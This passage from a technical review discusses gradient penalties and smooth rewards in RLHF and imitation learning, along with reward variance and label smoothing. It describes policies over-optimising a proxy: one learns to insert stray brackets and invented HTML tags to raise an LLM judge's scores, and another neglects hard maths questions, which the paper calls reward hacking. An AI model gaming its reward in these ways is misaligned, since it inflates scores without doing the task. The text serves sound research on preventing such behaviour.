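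The KL baseline on GSM8K is weaker. Ackermann and colleagues used a fixed λ of 0.05 without tuning it, and with fixed rules the baseline did worse than no penalty. They didn't tune c there either, but a smaller λ might have closed some of the gap.

The runs with a language-model judge show over-optimisation most clearly. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, had the correct solution and rated each answer from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the smaller policy learned to add stray brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy peaked early. The gradient norm rose as over-optimisation began, so it might be a warning sign.

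One comparison in the appendix is less favourable. In design tests on Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B, the explicit penalty reached at most 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for the KL penalty and 78.1% for resets in the earlier table, on the same model and task. The settings may not match exactly, and each test used a single random seed. Sampling fresh responses from the shifted policy in step 2, as the mathematics strictly requires, gave at most 53.0%.

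### Evidence for the role of flatness

In a run with resets, Ackermann and colleagues tracked the gradient norm, the largest drop in reward across 32 random changes to the weights, and the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current responses. All three fell within each cycle. This correlation doesn't establish causation, since many quantities stabilize as training converges.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it varied the penalty strength c. With a 0.5B policy on summaries, a larger c led to a lower Bradley-Terry loss on 4,096 pairs labelled by the gold reward model. A strong penalty brought the loss below its initial value, which the researchers never saw with a KL penalty or resets. Staying close to the initial policy therefore cannot explain the whole effect.

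The Bradley-Terry loss can fall without the proxy ranking responses more accurately. If the proxy scores the two responses in every pair 2 points apart and ranks half the pairs wrongly, its loss is 1.13. If the policy then moves to responses that the proxy scores only 0.2 points apart, and half the rankings are still wrong, the loss falls to 0.70. Reporting the share of correctly ranked pairs along with the loss would show whether the rankings improved or the score gaps only shrank.

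The experiments also measure sharpness by changing weights, never by editing responses or prompts, so they don't test the step from weights to responses.

The gains with fixed rules suggest the penalty helps for other reasons too. On the MATH categories where the initial model was right less than 20% of the time, accuracy fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000 without a penalty, but rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with the gradient penalty. The paper calls the decline a form of reward hacking, in which the policy concentrates on easy questions. Part of the reward was for formatting, but the correctness part was close to the true objective, so steadier optimisation would explain the improvement just as well as a more accurate reward would.

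### Smooth rewards in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning have long penalised the slope of a learned reward with respect to its inputs. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a classifier estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert's demonstrations, and the agent's reward is −log(1 − D). The classifier and the agent train at the same time, and if the classifier separates the agent's actions from the expert's too easily, the agent learns little from the reward.

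Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied a penalty on the average of (‖∇D‖ − k)², where ∇D is the gradient of the classifier D with respect to the state and action, and k is a target slope. On simulated robots, an unconstrained classifier performed worst of the alternatives they tested. They call local Lipschitz continuity of the reward a "sine qua non" for the imitation learning method, at least on the modest hardware they used.

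The reward is 1/(1 − D) times as steep as D, or 100 times as steep at D = 0.99, so limiting the slope of D does not by itself limit the slope of the reward. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) applies the penalty to the classifier's raw score z, before a sigmoid turns it into a probability. The reward is then log(1 + exp(z)), which is never steeper than z. The paper also describes spectral normalisation, which limits the classifier's Lipschitz constant to 1 everywhere, whereas a gradient penalty acts only at sampled points.

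That study trained more than 500,000 agents and qualified the earlier claim. According to Blondé and colleagues, it found that explicit Lipschitz methods were always among the best, but that ordinary regularisers such as dropout and weight decay often did as well. They reply that these regularisers also reduce the Lipschitz constant indirectly. That may be true, but if almost any regulariser counts as smoothing, the experiments cannot show whether smoothness or some other effect of regularisation helped. Spectral normalisation is still used. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports, without rigorous testing, that it appeared to make training more stable when applied to the classifier but made no noticeable difference when applied to the value network.

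The case for smooth rewards is harder to make in RLHF than in imitation learning. An imitation reward keeps changing as the agent learns, and its errors accumulate over many steps, whereas an RLHF reward model usually stays fixed and scores a whole response once. Robot actions are also continuous, so a slope predicts the effect of a small change. Tokens are discrete, so a penalty on a language reward model would have to use slopes with respect to token embeddings, which don't bound the effect of replacing one token with another. Consistency training avoids this problem by comparing whole paraphrases.

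### Low variance and slow training

A smoother reward can also make training slower, even if it ranks every response correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* attributes this to low variance in the proxy reward over the policy's own responses. For a policy with one weight per response, the gradient is nearly zero when all likely responses have nearly the same score. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average proxy or true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the proxy reward under the initial policy. Because a small initial gradient could grow quickly, the proof also shows that low variance keeps the higher derivatives small.

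For any initial policy with one weight per response, some reward model makes training arbitrarily slow even though it is perfectly accurate. Another model can rank almost every pair of responses wrongly and still improve the policy quickly, because it scores one good response far above the rest. The best reward model also depends on the policy, since the same model can separate one policy's responses well and another's barely.

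In the experiments, Pythia-2.8B was trained with several reward models, whose scores were first put on a common scale. One reward model, trained only on the policy's own responses, had a variance of 0.63 and ranked 66% of pairs of such responses correctly. A compressed version of the gold reward ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11, and it raised the gold reward more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training with a proxy raised the gold reward more than training with the gold reward itself, whose variance was 0.26. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner when a proxy was used, and sometimes fell.

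Best-of-n sampling has no such problem, because it uses only the ranking, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

A Lipschitz constant limits the variance directly. The variance is half the average squared difference in score between two independently drawn responses. If the reward is L-Lipschitz, it follows that

V ≤ (L²/2) × average squared distance between two responses.

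Halving L cuts this limit to a quarter. Smoothing causes problems when it shrinks useful score differences more than harmful ones. If it shrank all differences equally, a developer could compensate by multiplying the scores by a constant.

Suppose a policy gives the "5 mg" and "50 mg" answers equally often, with proxy scores of 0.90 and 0.10. A limit of 0.1 per character edit reduces the gap between the scores from 0.8 to 0.1. This lowers the variance from 0.16 to 0.0025 and quadruples the theorem's minimum training time. At λ = 0.1, smoothing also raises the closed-form policy's rate of wrong doses from 0.03% to 27%. The limit doesn't reduce a bonus of 0.002 per token for longer answers, which is well within it. Multiplying every score by eight would restore the gap between the doses, but it would also make the length bonus eight times as large.

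In general, the paper cautions that multiplying low-variance rewards also amplifies sampling noise. Its preliminary experiments with rescaling did not change the main trends.

The theorem suggests that the gradient penalty might also work in another way, since a policy can reduce its gradient by settling on responses that the proxy scores almost equally, whether or not those scores are right. However, the penalty didn't slow training. In the three repetitions with the 1.5B policy, runs with the gradient penalty stopped after 9 to 22 minutes, and runs with the KL penalty stopped after 20 to 41.

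### Smoothing labels

Some methods called "smoothing" change the training labels but don't limit how fast the reward varies between responses. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first with the second a thousand times, and the first with the third only once. The single comparison favours the third response with probability 27%. Whichever response wins, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between those two scores grows, so no finite gap minimises it. If the third response wins, a policy trained without a KL penalty ends up choosing it, even though its true reward is 0.

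Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's remedy is to update the labels along with the model. After each epoch, the label for every comparison moves from a definite win or loss towards the model's predicted probability. For pairs with many comparisons, the model learns the true preference rate. For a pair with only one, the label softens before the model has fitted it, so the comparison has little influence. They report better reward training than with fixed labels, both in simulations of this kind and with neural networks.

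Soft labels limit the score gap that minimizes the loss, but this limit doesn't depend on how similar the two responses are. With a label of 99%, the loss is lowest at a gap of 4.6 points, whether the responses differ by one character or by a thousand. A Lipschitz limit of 0.1 per character edit would allow a gap of at most 0.1 in the first case and 100 in the second.
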